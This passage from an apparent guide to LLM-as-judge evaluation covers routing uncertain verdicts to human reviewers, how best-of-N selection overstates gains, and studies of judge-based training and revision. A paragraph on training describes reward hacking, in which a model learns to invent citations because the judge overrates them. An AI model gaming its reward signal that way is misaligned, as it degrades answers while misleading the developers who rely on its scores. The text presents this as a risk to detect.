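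Items worth sending to a person for review include those with invalid verdicts, verdicts that change between runs or when the answers are swapped, and scores close to the pass mark. How much this helps depends on how well these signs predict the judge's mistakes.

Suppose a judge makes 110 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts, and 70 of them are among the 200 items it is least sure about. People check those 200 and get 5% wrong:

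| Plan | Cost at 2 cents per verdict and $2 per human check | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | $20 | 110 |
| People check 200 random items | $420 | about 98 |
| People check the 200 least certain items | $420 | 50 |
| People check everything | $2,000 | 50 |

In this invented case, referral matches full human review at about a fifth of the cost. Real judges may be much less helpful. Sunkavalli calibrated the harshest of the cheap judges with 100 human-scored essays, and it still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. After the best calibration, the typical error across all the judges was 154 points. If errors follow a bell curve, a score must be about 250 points from the pass mark for the result to be 95% certain. With a pass mark of 600, people would have to check almost every essay scored between 350 and 850.

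Judges can also be wrong when their scores show no uncertainty. Li tested rules for referring answers from a cheap judge to an expensive one, to detect a fall in quality that the cheap judge missed. Referring answers that the cheap judge scored near the boundary worked only when most answers were referred, which cost 87–89% as much as using the expensive judge throughout. Referring more answers on a topic once evidence of a problem had built up took longer to detect the fall, but needed only 21–28% of the full cost. Li's experiment involved two models and no human reviewers, but referrals to people would have the same weakness. Teams should therefore also have people check a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts.

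### When scores select or train models

Errors matter more when a developer uses a judge to choose answers, because the highest score often goes to an answer that the judge has overrated. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the judge picks one. Suppose true quality varies between answers with a standard deviation of q, and the judge's errors are independent of quality with a standard deviation of e. If both follow bell curves, the chosen answer's average advantage over a typical answer is:

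- **according to the judge:** m × √(q² + e²)
- **in true quality:** m × q² / √(q² + e²)

Here m is how far the best of N random draws lies above the mean, in standard deviations. It is 1.03 for 4 answers and 2.16 for 40. With q = 10 points and e = 5:

| Answers to choose from | Gain according to the judge | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 24.2 | 19.3 | 4.8 |

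Selection still helps, but the judge's scores make the benefit look larger than it is, and this gap grows with the number of answers. A developer should therefore measure the gain with human raters or a different judge.

Training can do more damage because the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. Suppose a judge adds 5 points for an invented citation, and 2% of answers contain one. The average error is 0.1 points, which would be hard to notice in an ordinary evaluation. If the model learns to invent a citation in every answer, its average score rises by almost 5 points while its answers get worse.

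Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate judgments don't always lead to better models. They trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, using one of two judges to supply the rewards, and had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, grade the results. One judge, gpt-oss-20b, was less accurate when it gave 0-to-10 ratings than when it gave true-or-false verdicts, yet the ratings produced better models in seven of its eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties, and GRPO learns nothing from a question when every answer earns the same reward.

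Asking judges for the verdict before the explanation gave the best results in 12 of 16 comparisons, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. This seems to conflict with Soumik's finding that judges do better when they reason first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a faulty explanation and then base its verdict on it.

They also used judges to improve answers without training the model:

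- **Best-of-N selection** raised the average grade by 7.8 points with 4 answers and by 17.2 with 40. That is 2.2 times as much, close to the 2.1 that the formula predicts, so there is no sign that the judges' errors were cancelling out the benefit of more choice.
- **One revision based on the judge's feedback** raised the average grade in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.
- **Beam search**, in which the judge scores unfinished answers and the model continues the most promising ones, had mixed results. It raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's grade on medical questions from 26.4 to as much as 52.3, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's on scientific questions from 55.1 to between 40.5 and 54.8.

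Another language model assigned the grades, so a doctor or scientist might not recognise all of these gains as improvements. Both the judge and the grader could miss a flaw that the rubric doesn't mention.

Zhang and Yang looked for signs that repeated revision exploits a particular judge. After six rounds, they found no moderate or large gain beyond what generic feedback produced. But six rounds give far less opportunity to exploit a judge's weaknesses than thousands of training steps, and each round started without memory of the earlier ones.

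A developer who trains a model on a judge's scores should keep a second judge and some human graders out of the training loop and have them regularly grade new answers, especially those with the highest rewards. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the other grades level off or fall, the model is probably learning to exploit the judge's errors, and the developer should pause training and fix the judge.
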